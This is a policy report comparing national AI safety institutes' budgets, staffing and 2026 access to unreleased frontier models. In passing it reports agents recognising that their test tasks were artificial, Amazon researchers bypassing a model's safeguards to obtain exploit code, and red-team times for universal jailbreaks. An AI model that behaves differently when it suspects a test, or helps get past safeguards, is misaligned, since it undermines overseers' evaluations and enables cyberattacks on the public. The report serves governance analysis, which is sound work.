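The institute's funding has grown much faster than its staff. It received ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) in the supplementary budget for the financial year that ended in March 2025. The next year's supplementary budget provided 23 times as much, ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million), to strengthen it. That is almost six times the $10 million that Congress appropriated for CAISI for fiscal year 2026.

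The comparison with CAISI is misleading, however, because much of the new money pays for work done outside the institute. The institute will commission AIST, a national industrial research institute, to study robots that work alongside people. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) describes another part of the money, which passes from the Cabinet Office to METI, then to IPA, and finally to private contractors. By March 2027 this part should produce a guide and a testing tool for the newest AI systems, three datasets, an evaluation program and a proposed certification scheme.

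Supplementary budgets are also poorly suited to hiring permanent staff, because an engineer thinking of leaving a company will want to know whether the new job will exist in three years. The ruling party asked for stable annual funding from both the Cabinet Office and METI, and in April the government was still studying how to provide it.

Some of the money is meant to give the institute its own testing capacity. It plans to build a secure environment for evaluating frontier models, then test whether they could be misused, for example to make chemical or biological weapons. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods, developing tools and discussing technical trends. The Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum's main topics does not list access to unreleased models.

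### Canada: an office, a laboratory and a charity

Canada divides its institute's work among three organisations. A government office handles policy and international cooperation, the National Research Council (the federal research agency) carries out projects for the government, and CIFAR, a research charity, funds academics. It is unclear how many people work on AI safety at each or how much each spends a year.

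Japan's Cabinet Office groups Canada with Singapore and South Korea as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community, while the British and American governments build up their own ability to evaluate models. This description fits Canada better than South Korea, whose evaluators work inside a state research institute.

The Canadian institute worked with Singapore on a study of models that grade other models' answers, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with AISI. The project funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control and in line with human values. The Japanese paper puts the fund at about ¥3 billion, or £15 million at the exchange rate it uses. AISI has been distributing a similar amount in research grants, so the two figures probably include some of the same money. Canada's share is unclear.

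Grants are a good way to improve testing methods. In the joint test of AI agents, for example, some agents recognised that their tasks were artificial, which makes it hard to know how they would behave in real life. A university team could spend two years on this problem, while testers at a government institute would have to move on to the next model. Grants can also fund work by professors who would never apply for a government job.

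They are much less useful when a government needs an answer quickly. Suppose a developer offers Canada access to a new model two weeks before its release. Officials would have to find suitable academics who were available immediately, agree on confidentiality and provide secure computers. Some academics might refuse because they could not publish the results. Permanent testers could start the same day, perhaps with tools that grant-funded researchers had developed.

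Like the EU's AI Office, Canada would need its own experts to judge the work it commissions. The National Research Council is the obvious place for them, because it can employ researchers permanently and the government can choose their projects. If the council has only a few people for this work, more grants to universities will not make up for the shortage.

### India: a hub and its universities

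India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central body chooses the priorities and universities and other institutions carry out the projects. Researchers across the country can therefore contribute without moving to New Delhi.

India's languages are a good reason to work this way. In the joint test of agents, the models that marked the agents' work did worst in Telugu and Hindi. A university in Hyderabad could recruit Telugu speakers to check the translations and mark a large set of answers, which other institutes could use to improve their marking software. This would help test frontier models, even if the university had no access to unreleased ones.

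India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The international network of AI safety institutes met alongside the summit and published a paper on where its members agreed about evaluation. The Japanese institute's July 2026 list of the network's ten members includes Canada and Japan but not India.

Hosting a summit takes diplomats and organisers, so it is weak evidence that a country can test models. It is unclear how many people work at the hub, what the institute spends in a year, how many of its university projects had produced working tools by late 2026, and whether any Indian regulator uses such tools. A project on detecting deepfakes, for instance, might end with a paper and a demonstration, but the police would need software that someone updates whenever a new image generator appears.

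### Secondment, grants and university projects compared

All three methods let a government use experts it does not permanently employ, so they can look alike. But academics usually propose the question and own the result under a grant, while in a university project the government chooses the subject and can specify what it wants to receive.

| | Secondment | Research grant | University project |
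|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff arrive within months and can take on urgent work | Slow to start, with results after a year or more | Slow to start, but the government can set a deadline |
| Cost | Low if the lender keeps paying the salary | Limited to the grant | Limited to the contract, plus supervision |
| Who keeps the knowledge | The lender, once the secondee returns | The university | The university, unless the government gets the code and can run it |
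| Independence from industry | Depends on the lender | Good, unless the researchers also need company money | The same, though the government chooses the subject |

Secondment is the fastest of the three. Japan gave ministries two to five months to send their officials, whereas Spain's AESIA needed more than 15 months to fill 19 posts through a competition. But secondment reduces continuity. With 13 secondees who stay 18 months on average, the institute would have to replace eight or nine every year. A secondee who stayed that long and needed six months to learn the job would have only a year left to do it well.

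Secondees take their knowledge back to their ministries when they leave. The ruling party wanted every ministry to send someone partly because every ministry will need people who understand AI safety. A health official who has spent a year writing guidelines for medical AI may be more useful back at the health ministry than at the institute. This is much less true of specialists in attacking frontier models, since most ministries have no such work for them.

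Secondment also carries the greatest risk to independence. An official from METI will return to a ministry that wants Japanese AI companies to grow, and someone on loan from a developer would have an even stronger reason to avoid embarrassing a future employer. Academics are freer to publish unfavorable findings, but many need computing power and model access that companies can provide. A government can reduce this dependence by giving researchers time on public computers, but they still need the developer's permission to examine a closed model.

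Grants and projects are cheap partly because the government doesn't have to keep a team together between them. When the money runs out, the doctoral student who wrote the software may take a job elsewhere, and the next team will have to work out how it runs. Requiring universities to hand over their code and data helps only if the government has an engineer who can use them. The permanent researchers Japan is trying to hire therefore matter more than the 13 officials it is borrowing, because permanent staff could maintain what the contractors build and train each new group of secondees.

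## Who could test the most advanced models in 2026

Even a government with a permanent team of skilled testers can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. In 2026 several governments wanted to examine the same few American models, mainly because they had become very good at hacking. The table shows what AISI and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI | ENISA |
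|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Tested it | No access in May |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | Tested Fable 5 before release | Testing Mythos 5 by September 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No access before release | No access |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Tested it before release | Had access by September 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly no access before release | Unclear |
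| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced September 30 | Testing it by October 12 | Unclear |

### Mythos Preview and its first partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company let approved organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the project has about 40 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google, and that AISI is the only one outside the United States.

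AISI had results within days. On April 15 the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) warned companies that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattacks than earlier models. Mythos was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Even one success would show that the attack was possible, but ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60%).

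Access was uneven within the American government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and White House offices from about late April. But the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access weeks after the announcement. Several American banks also had Mythos. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have it so they could compete fairly.

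By May 11 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided saying whether it had asked for access, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model unprompted, and the Commission hoped for a similar arrangement with Anthropic (Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026)).

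Anthropic offered ENISA access after a meeting in San Francisco in late May, and the two sides then spent months negotiating its type and scope. According to Info.sk, one sensitive question was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to the preview. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which had come out nine days earlier. The agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

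If Info.sk's list is right, the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India had no access to Mythos Preview in April. It is unclear whether any of them later obtained it or Mythos 5. Anthropic says it does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models, and the main topics of its memorandum with the Japanese institute do not include such access. All four institutes could presumably test Fable 5 as ordinary customers, but only with its safeguards switched on.

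### The export controls of June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before its launch.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this included foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Taken literally, the order also covered AISI's British staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

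The Commerce Department issued the order under export control powers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of its kind. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, which would explain why the order applied to people already in the country. In a letter obtained by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). But the order applied to allies as well.

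The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

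Anthropic also complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and argued that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models if the law set out a fair and transparent process.

The controls ended on June 30 after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic was still coordinating wider access with officials, and ENISA had to wait until September.

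When the controls ended, Anthropic promised American agencies earlier access to important new models, help from its staff, and computing power for tests. It did not make the same promises to foreign institutes.

The episode worried British politicians. In the House of Lords on June 16, the government pointed out that AISI had been one of the few organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, and mentioned £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware (Parallel Parliament). eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still warning in July about Britain's reliance on American-controlled models. The £1.6 billion will not end that reliance soon, because Britain has no major frontier developer of its own.

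### The dispute over AISI's access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not been able to test it before release, although comparable American organisations had. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the Financial Times relied on people familiar with the matter.

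AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had complained on September 7 that AISI took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting about AI and the workforce. De Zoete told him that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. The Cabinet Office said the same about Astra (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

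De Zoete also wrote that AISI could test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. This defence is partly right, because if two companies' best models have similar abilities, tests of one give a fair idea of what the other can do. But each company builds its own safeguards, so a test of Astra would not show how easily an attacker could get round an Anthropic model's.

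On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Its unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, who had already gained influence over model testing in June. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately replied.

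It is therefore fairly likely that the White House made such a request, but much less certain that the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request does explain it, but according to Mint, Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and the reports do not date the request. A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that is true, AISI's test of Astra is hard to explain unless the American reviewers finished early enough to leave AISI time for testing before the release.

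The reports came while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations in New York, proposing that Britain act as an "honest broker" on AI and that AISI play a leading role. British officials played down the effect on AISI. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to models more widely.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied for the White House to change its position, according to the Telegraph, which first reported the reversal. Narayan credited the reversal to a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives, NDTV Profit reports. In a speech at Imperial College London on October 12, he announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

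AISI's testing of Argon is weak evidence that its access had fully recovered. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, and it had announced Argon almost two weeks before the speech. Narayan did not list all the models AISI was testing, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. The terms of any agreement with the White House are also unclear. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

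AISI was the only foreign partner with access to Mythos in April. It had about the same staff and budget in September, but its skill and money were not enough to get it the next version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA had no access to Mythos in May but did in September, and there is no sign that it became much better at testing models in between. Decisions by Anthropic and the American government caused both changes in access. It is unclear which of them kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but the June order shows that the government can cut off foreign testers even when the company objects.

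### Why American officials wanted to go first

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. This makes sense for a model that finds unknown software flaws, because whoever has it first can repair their own systems before anyone else can attack them. Each organisation given access also raises the risk that someone will steal or leak the model.

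Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, argues that the American government has a broader motive, because it increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that relies on early access might then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. According to The Next Web, McBride considers any British strategy that depends on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

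If American agencies reviewed a model first, AISI might still be able to test it before release, but it could have very little time. The June executive order allows up to 30 days for the voluntary American review. If a developer had a model ready 30 days before launch, AISI would have ten days to test it after a 20-day American review. If the review took all 30 days, AISI would get the model at the same time as the public.

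Those days matter for Britain's own defences. Narayan said the government had cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If British officials received a model five days before its release, they would probably still be repairing the flaws it had found when attackers got it too. British hospitals and banks also use much of the same software as American ones, so fixes made in the United States would protect them too, but only once they were available in Britain.

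The British government's main objection was that "these risks do not stop at national borders". Its officials also feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. In his view, excluding AISI could deprive American companies of useful findings about their own models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

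### Whether a legal right would have worked better

The EU has the kind of power Newton-Rex wants, but the Commission could not demand access to a model until August 2, 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model if a developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office must consult the member states through the AI Board before it evaluates a model.

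Another regulation, in force since August 10, sets out how this should work (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). According to EUR-Lex, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline, and may set a minimum connection speed. Without a minimum, a developer could technically comply but make the connection too slow for practical testing. Attacks like AISI's anthrax test can take thousands of prompts. At one prompt a minute, 5,000 prompts would take about three and a half days, and the team might need to repeat the attack many times.

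Draft rules would have allowed the European Commission to inspect source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. That is much deeper access than a tester gets by sending prompts. It is unclear how much of it the Commission could obtain in practice.

The Commission has asked developers for information, but there is no public sign that it has used its Article 92 power to evaluate models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an evaluation as a possible next step if the answers are insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first actions are always requests for information, though investigations are possible (ECO). ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about five weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect,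 and those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to reach an agreement. But the Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement", and the negotiations had begun long before the powers took effect.

The Commission's power to demand access would probably help most against a reluctant company. ENISA and Anthropic spent more than three months agreeing on the terms of access, whereas the Commission could have set the terms and a deadline itself and fined Anthropic for refusing. Using this power would have been slower than AISI's voluntary arrangement, because the Commission would normally have had to ask for information and consult the member states first.

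It would help much less with an unreleased model, because the Commission does not plan to apply the AI Act during testing unless a model escapes. AISI does much of its most useful work during that period.

Mythos 5.1 is a harder case, because Anthropic had released it, but only to American organisations. The company could argue that it had never put the model on the European market. The Commission might reply that the AI Act regulates models as well as the products built on them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same model, and Europeans can buy Fable 5. If the same is true of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the Commission could try to use the version sold in Europe as grounds for demanding access to the underlying model. It is unclear whether the courts would accept this.

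A ban by the American government would cause the most trouble. Suppose the Commission had ordered access to Fable 5 for its own testers while the June export controls were in force, and its enforcement powers had already taken effect. The Commission's staff were foreign nationals under the American order, so Anthropic would have had to disobey either the Commission or the American government. The Commission could have fined Anthropic heavily, but the company would very probably have obeyed the American order because its offices and most of its staff are in the United States. The Commission would have achieved nothing by taking Fable 5 off the European market, because Anthropic had already switched it off.

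## What explains the differences between states

The table puts the main bodies side by side. "Unknown" means that there is no reliable public figure. Dollar amounts are approximate.

| Body | Date of figures | Total staff | Technical staff | Money per year | Hiring | Nationality | Power to compel developers | Unreleased frontier models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Aug. 2025 (total), July 2026 (technical) | About 250 | Over 100 | $80m planned, 2026/27 | Special allowance, pay up to £145,000 | Almost any, for technical posts | None | Yes, with a gap in September |
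| US: CAISI | Fiscal year 2026 | Unknown (estimates from 30 to 80) | Unknown | $15m | Federal pay scale, with exceptions | Unknown | None | Yes |
| EU: AI Office | July 2026 | 145, with 38 in AI Safety | 20–40 in AI Safety | Unknown | Rigid pay scales, slow selection | EU citizens | Yes, since August 2 | None known |
| Germany: Bundesnetzagentur | July 2026 | 35 planned posts for AI | Unknown | $8m planned | Civil service grades | Unknown | Yes, over AI products | None known |
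| Spain: AESIA | July 2026 | Unknown (19 posts filled) | Unknown | Unknown | Civil service competition | Unknown | Yes, over AI products | None known |
| France: INESIA | Feb. 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Uses member institutes' staff | Unknown | None | None known |
| China: CAC | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Civil service exam | Chinese citizens | Yes | Chinese chatbots before public launch |
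| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Sept. 2026 | Unknown | 6 evaluators | Unknown | Through a state research institute | Unknown | Ministry only | None known |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | 2025 | Unknown | Unknown (about 15 names on two joint tests) | Under $7.7m | Through a university | Probably open to foreigners | None | No priority access from Anthropic |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | April 2026 | 31 | Unknown | $59m in one supplementary budget | Civil service pay, secondment | Unknown | None | None known |
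| Canada: AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Research council staff, grants | Unknown | None | None known |
| India: AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | University projects | Unknown | None known | None known |

*Who Can Change Course?*, which compares the United States, China and France, treats a capacity as unresolved rather than as zero when the evidence is missing. This caution matters most for China, because the CAC may employ hundreds of engineers or hardly any.

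Governments that publish a lot tend to look more capable. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of disinformation laws, gives African and Asia-Pacific countries the highest average scores for legal powers. But its most detailed examples of enforcement come from Singapore and the European Commission, which report extensively on their work. The survey suggests that enforcement may be more visible there than elsewhere without being more common.

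Government bodies that oversee AI differ in how much money and how many technical staff they have, and in whether they can test models before release. Those with more resources do not necessarily have better access. CAISI, for instance, has little money but good access. An explanation may therefore account well for one difference and badly for the other.

### Wealth and home-grown developers

Income seems to matter between rich and poor countries. The World Internet Conference graded 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones on their readiness to govern frontier AI, and the high-income group scored well above the others. The other two groups had similar overall grades, although three countries are too few to say much about poorer states in general. Among rich countries, wealth and size are not decisive, since the largest economies do not always have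 the largest testing bodies.

Wealth explains very little of the difference among rich countries. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, yet CAISI has less than a fifth of AISI's money. Singapore led joint tests in which much larger countries only took part. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada had run a model in any of the joint exercises. Canada translated and annotated material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, a role close to Kenya's, though Canada is far richer. Any G7 government could easily afford a budget like AISI's, so wealth is probably a minimum condition that all the rich countries in the table meet.

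Having frontier developers at home helps the governments of the United States and China get models early and put pressure on the companies. American agencies can ask for access to models before release, and the CAC sees Chinese chatbots before the public does. But having developers at home does not lead to a large testing team. The largest team in the table belongs to Britain, which has no major developer of its own, although AISI can recruit from Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London.

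*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that matter in AI but host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to have their models evaluated. This fits the idea that governments struggle to regulate companies they can neither license nor tax.

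The study left out governments with developers at home, so it can't show that they do better. It does mention California's SB 53 as a useful comparison. Like many of the laws in the study, SB 53 has no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. Several of the leading developers are based in California, so having developers at home gives a government power over them that it may choose not to use. Of the seven explanations, the location of developers best accounts for differences in access to unreleased models, but it explains almost none of the differences in budgets and staff.

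### Laws and hiring rules

A parliament that gives a body legal duties has a reason to fund them. Germany's AI bill, for example, came with a calculation of the posts and money its network regulator would need. But AISI built its team without a statute, while South Korea has a general AI law but only six evaluators. Canada also set up its institute without an AI law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reported that February that the institute was new and that the country's proposed AI and Data Act had failed in a parliamentary committee.

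A legal mandate guarantees that someone is responsible for AI, but it is a poor predictor of how many people can test a model, partly because governments can give the work to people they already employ. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies they mapped had mandates older than the rules on general-purpose AI, and that duties to report incidents often use channels set up for other purposes, such as financial supervision or data protection. A legislature can therefore pass an AI law without anyone hiring an engineer. When a law does create posts, many go to lawyers and administrators, as some of the AI Office's planned posts will.

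Freedom from civil service pay and hiring rules better predicts how many technical staff a body has. People familiar with hiring at the AI Office told Transformer that slow selection and a small pool of EU citizens made posts hard to fill, which is more direct evidence than a correlation between rules and headcounts. AISI largely avoided both problems. Britain's i.AI, which needed similar engineers but had to follow ordinary rules, filled only 46 of its 70 promised posts.

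Flexible hiring rules don't explain CAISI's size so well, because it can offer salaries about as high as AISI's and is still much smaller. Singapore's institute is also small, though it can hire as a university does. Both have much less money than AISI, so flexible rules would not have given them a team of a hundred. Japan's institute has a large new budget but is held to civil service pay. Most likely, flexible rules help a government hire technical staff but make little difference without enough money. If Japan's government accepts the ruling party's proposal for higher salaries, the institute's hiring over the following year would be a good test of this explanation.

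### Leaders, laboratories and alliances

Support from the head of government could explain both AISI's funding and its exemptions. In 2023 many people doubted that Britain needed a public body to test AI, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes critics who thought it would slow innovation or duplicate the companies' work. Rishi Sunak put £100 million into AISI's predecessor before the team had tested anything, so he can't have been rewarding good results. The CAC's powers in China also fit this explanation, since Xi Jinping chairs the Party commission it serves.

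Support for AI safety institutes at their founding does not explain how they later diverged. Britain and the United States both announced their institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 study by the think tank IAPS, grouped them with Japan's institute as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. By 2026 the three had very different budgets and staff numbers, which their shared design cannot explain.

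Political support after the founding is a likelier reason. AISI has kept its role under three prime ministers from two parties. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days and then stopped the center from publishing assessments. In Japan, the prime minister set a target of 200 staff almost two years after the institute opened. The institute's funding rose sharply at around the same time, but it still had only 31 staff four months later, in April 2026, so hiring engineers evidently takes longer than increasing a budget.

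Support from political leaders probably explains AISI's fast start, and continuing support probably explains why it kept growing. This explanation could be circular, because it is easy to look back at any successful agency and find a politician who supported it. Money committed before the results are known, like Sunak's £100 million, is better evidence than speeches.

A country that already has research institutes should be able to start testing sooner. Singapore could because its government gave a new role to an existing university centre. Australia may be another example. It ran its own tests in two of the joint exercises, whose reports came out in mid-2025 (Adan et al.). But according to the blog hey.paris, the government didn't announce the Australian AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding, until that November. Researchers in some existing body must have done the earlier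 work.

Access to older technical organisations cannot explain why countries differ so much, because most of the countries in the table have them and use them. Japan's AI safety institute has five technical partners, CAISI is part of NIST, and Canada relies on its National Research Council. This access may explain why so many AI safety institutes are inside older organisations, but not why one has over a hundred technical staff and another has six evaluators.

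Security ties with the United States probably matter most for access to American models. Britain is in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the British and American governments also promised in 2025 to exchange staff between AISI and CAISI. In April 2026 AISI was the only foreign partner with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

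Canada and Australia are in the same alliance, and Japan and South Korea are military allies of the United States, but there is no sign that any of the four had similar access. The June export controls applied to all foreigners. Britain's close ties did not prevent it from losing access in September, though they may have helped a British minister get that decision reversed within weeks. Security ties therefore seem to help with access without guaranteeing it. Britain is the only country with both close ties and a large team of testers, so nobody can say how much each contributed to its access.

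### Different aims

Some of the differences may reflect what governments want from oversight. The CAC needs people who know the political limits on what a chatbot can say, so that they can check whether its answers are acceptable. The AI Office needs lawyers and engineers who can tell whether a developer has met its duties. AISI needs hackers, chemists and biologists because its main aim is to find dangerous abilities in AI models.

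AISI's published results show what the last kind of staff can find out. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports how long AISI's red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safeguards. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. But the report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, and AISI's red team would be little help in deciding whether a company had broken copyright law.

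The laws also define harm differently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares current American state bills with the EU's rules for frontier models. The American bills define a catastrophe by thresholds such as 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and harm to the environment. The AI Office therefore needs a wider range of specialists than a body that looks only for weapons and hacking risks, but it has fewer technical staff than AISI.

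Comparing a government's results with its own targets is a fairly good way to tell whether it lacks ability or has different aims. Japan's AI Safety Institute and the EU's AI Office both have fewer staff than their governments planned, so both have trouble doing what they set out to do.

In the United States and South Korea, the shortage of testing capacity looks more like a choice than a lack of money, because both governments could have moved funds to testing from much larger research and AI budgets. Either explanation could apply to China. The Cyberspace Administration of China checks mostly for forbidden content, and the government has no public target for testing dangerous abilities that could be used to judge its capacity.

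International rivalry may help explain these differences. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built strong states because they needed taxes and administrators to fight wars. In *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, Wang (2025) argues that competition in AI now has a similar effect, and that governments invest more when their leaders see the rivalry as more intense. Wang finds this pattern in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore.

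Most of the capacity Wang describes is for building AI, such as raising capital, directing industry and running research networks. If rivalry also strengthened oversight, the United States would probably have a large civilian testing centre, but it does not. CAISI has gained some work from the rivalry, though, because the administration wants to know how good Chinese models are.

### Bradford and Carpenter on where influence comes from

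In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, argues that companies outside Europe follow European rules when five conditions are met. The EU must have a large market, the regulatory capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also protect something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as European consumers, and it must be impractical or too expensive for companies to make a separate product for Europe.

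Bradford's account shows what the EU could lose without regulatory capacity, though it does not explain why some governments have more of it than others. She uses the term to mean expertise and resources as well as the power to punish. If developers come to believe the AI Office can't tell a good safety report from a bad one, they have less reason to change how they build models, however large the maximum fine is.

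Specialists disagree about whether her last condition holds for AI, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Some argue that AI differs from data privacy. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply with the EU's privacy law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries, whereas an AI developer can cheaply sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europe. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a separate European version would be expensive.

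The events of 2026 partly support both sides. In June, Anthropic could not block foreigners from using Fable 5 without also blocking Americans, but in September it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. Developers can apparently divide the market by nationality more easily when they choose a few customers individually than when they sell to millions. The EU therefore has a better chance of influencing mass-market models than the restricted ones that worry security officials most.

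*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, examines how American government departments gained the freedom to act on their own judgment between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won a lot of freedom, while the Interior Department did not. Carpenter argues that officials in the successful departments first showed they could do something useful that nobody else could, then built support among many groups, which made it politically damaging to overrule them.

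AISI fits this pattern well. Its supporters include ministers, security agencies and some of the developers it tests. When a developer lists one of AISI's findings in its report on a model, outsiders learn that AISI can find things developers missed.

CAISI also has supporters, including a Republican senator and OpenAI. They did not prevent the halt to its publications in June, and the halt made it harder for CAISI to win new supporters, because an agency that cannot publish its findings has few other ways to show people outside government what it can do. The departments Carpenter studied took decades to build their reputations, while AISI is only three years old. The loss of access in September also shows a limit to his account, because a good reputation in London does not prevent an official in Washington from cutting off access.

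### Whether expertise or legal power should come first

Britain built up expertise and put off legislation, while the EU legislated first and then tried to hire experts. Supporters of the British approach can point to AISI, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits with earning enough trust from developers to test models before deployment. A regulator might have had to spend that time in legal disputes with them.

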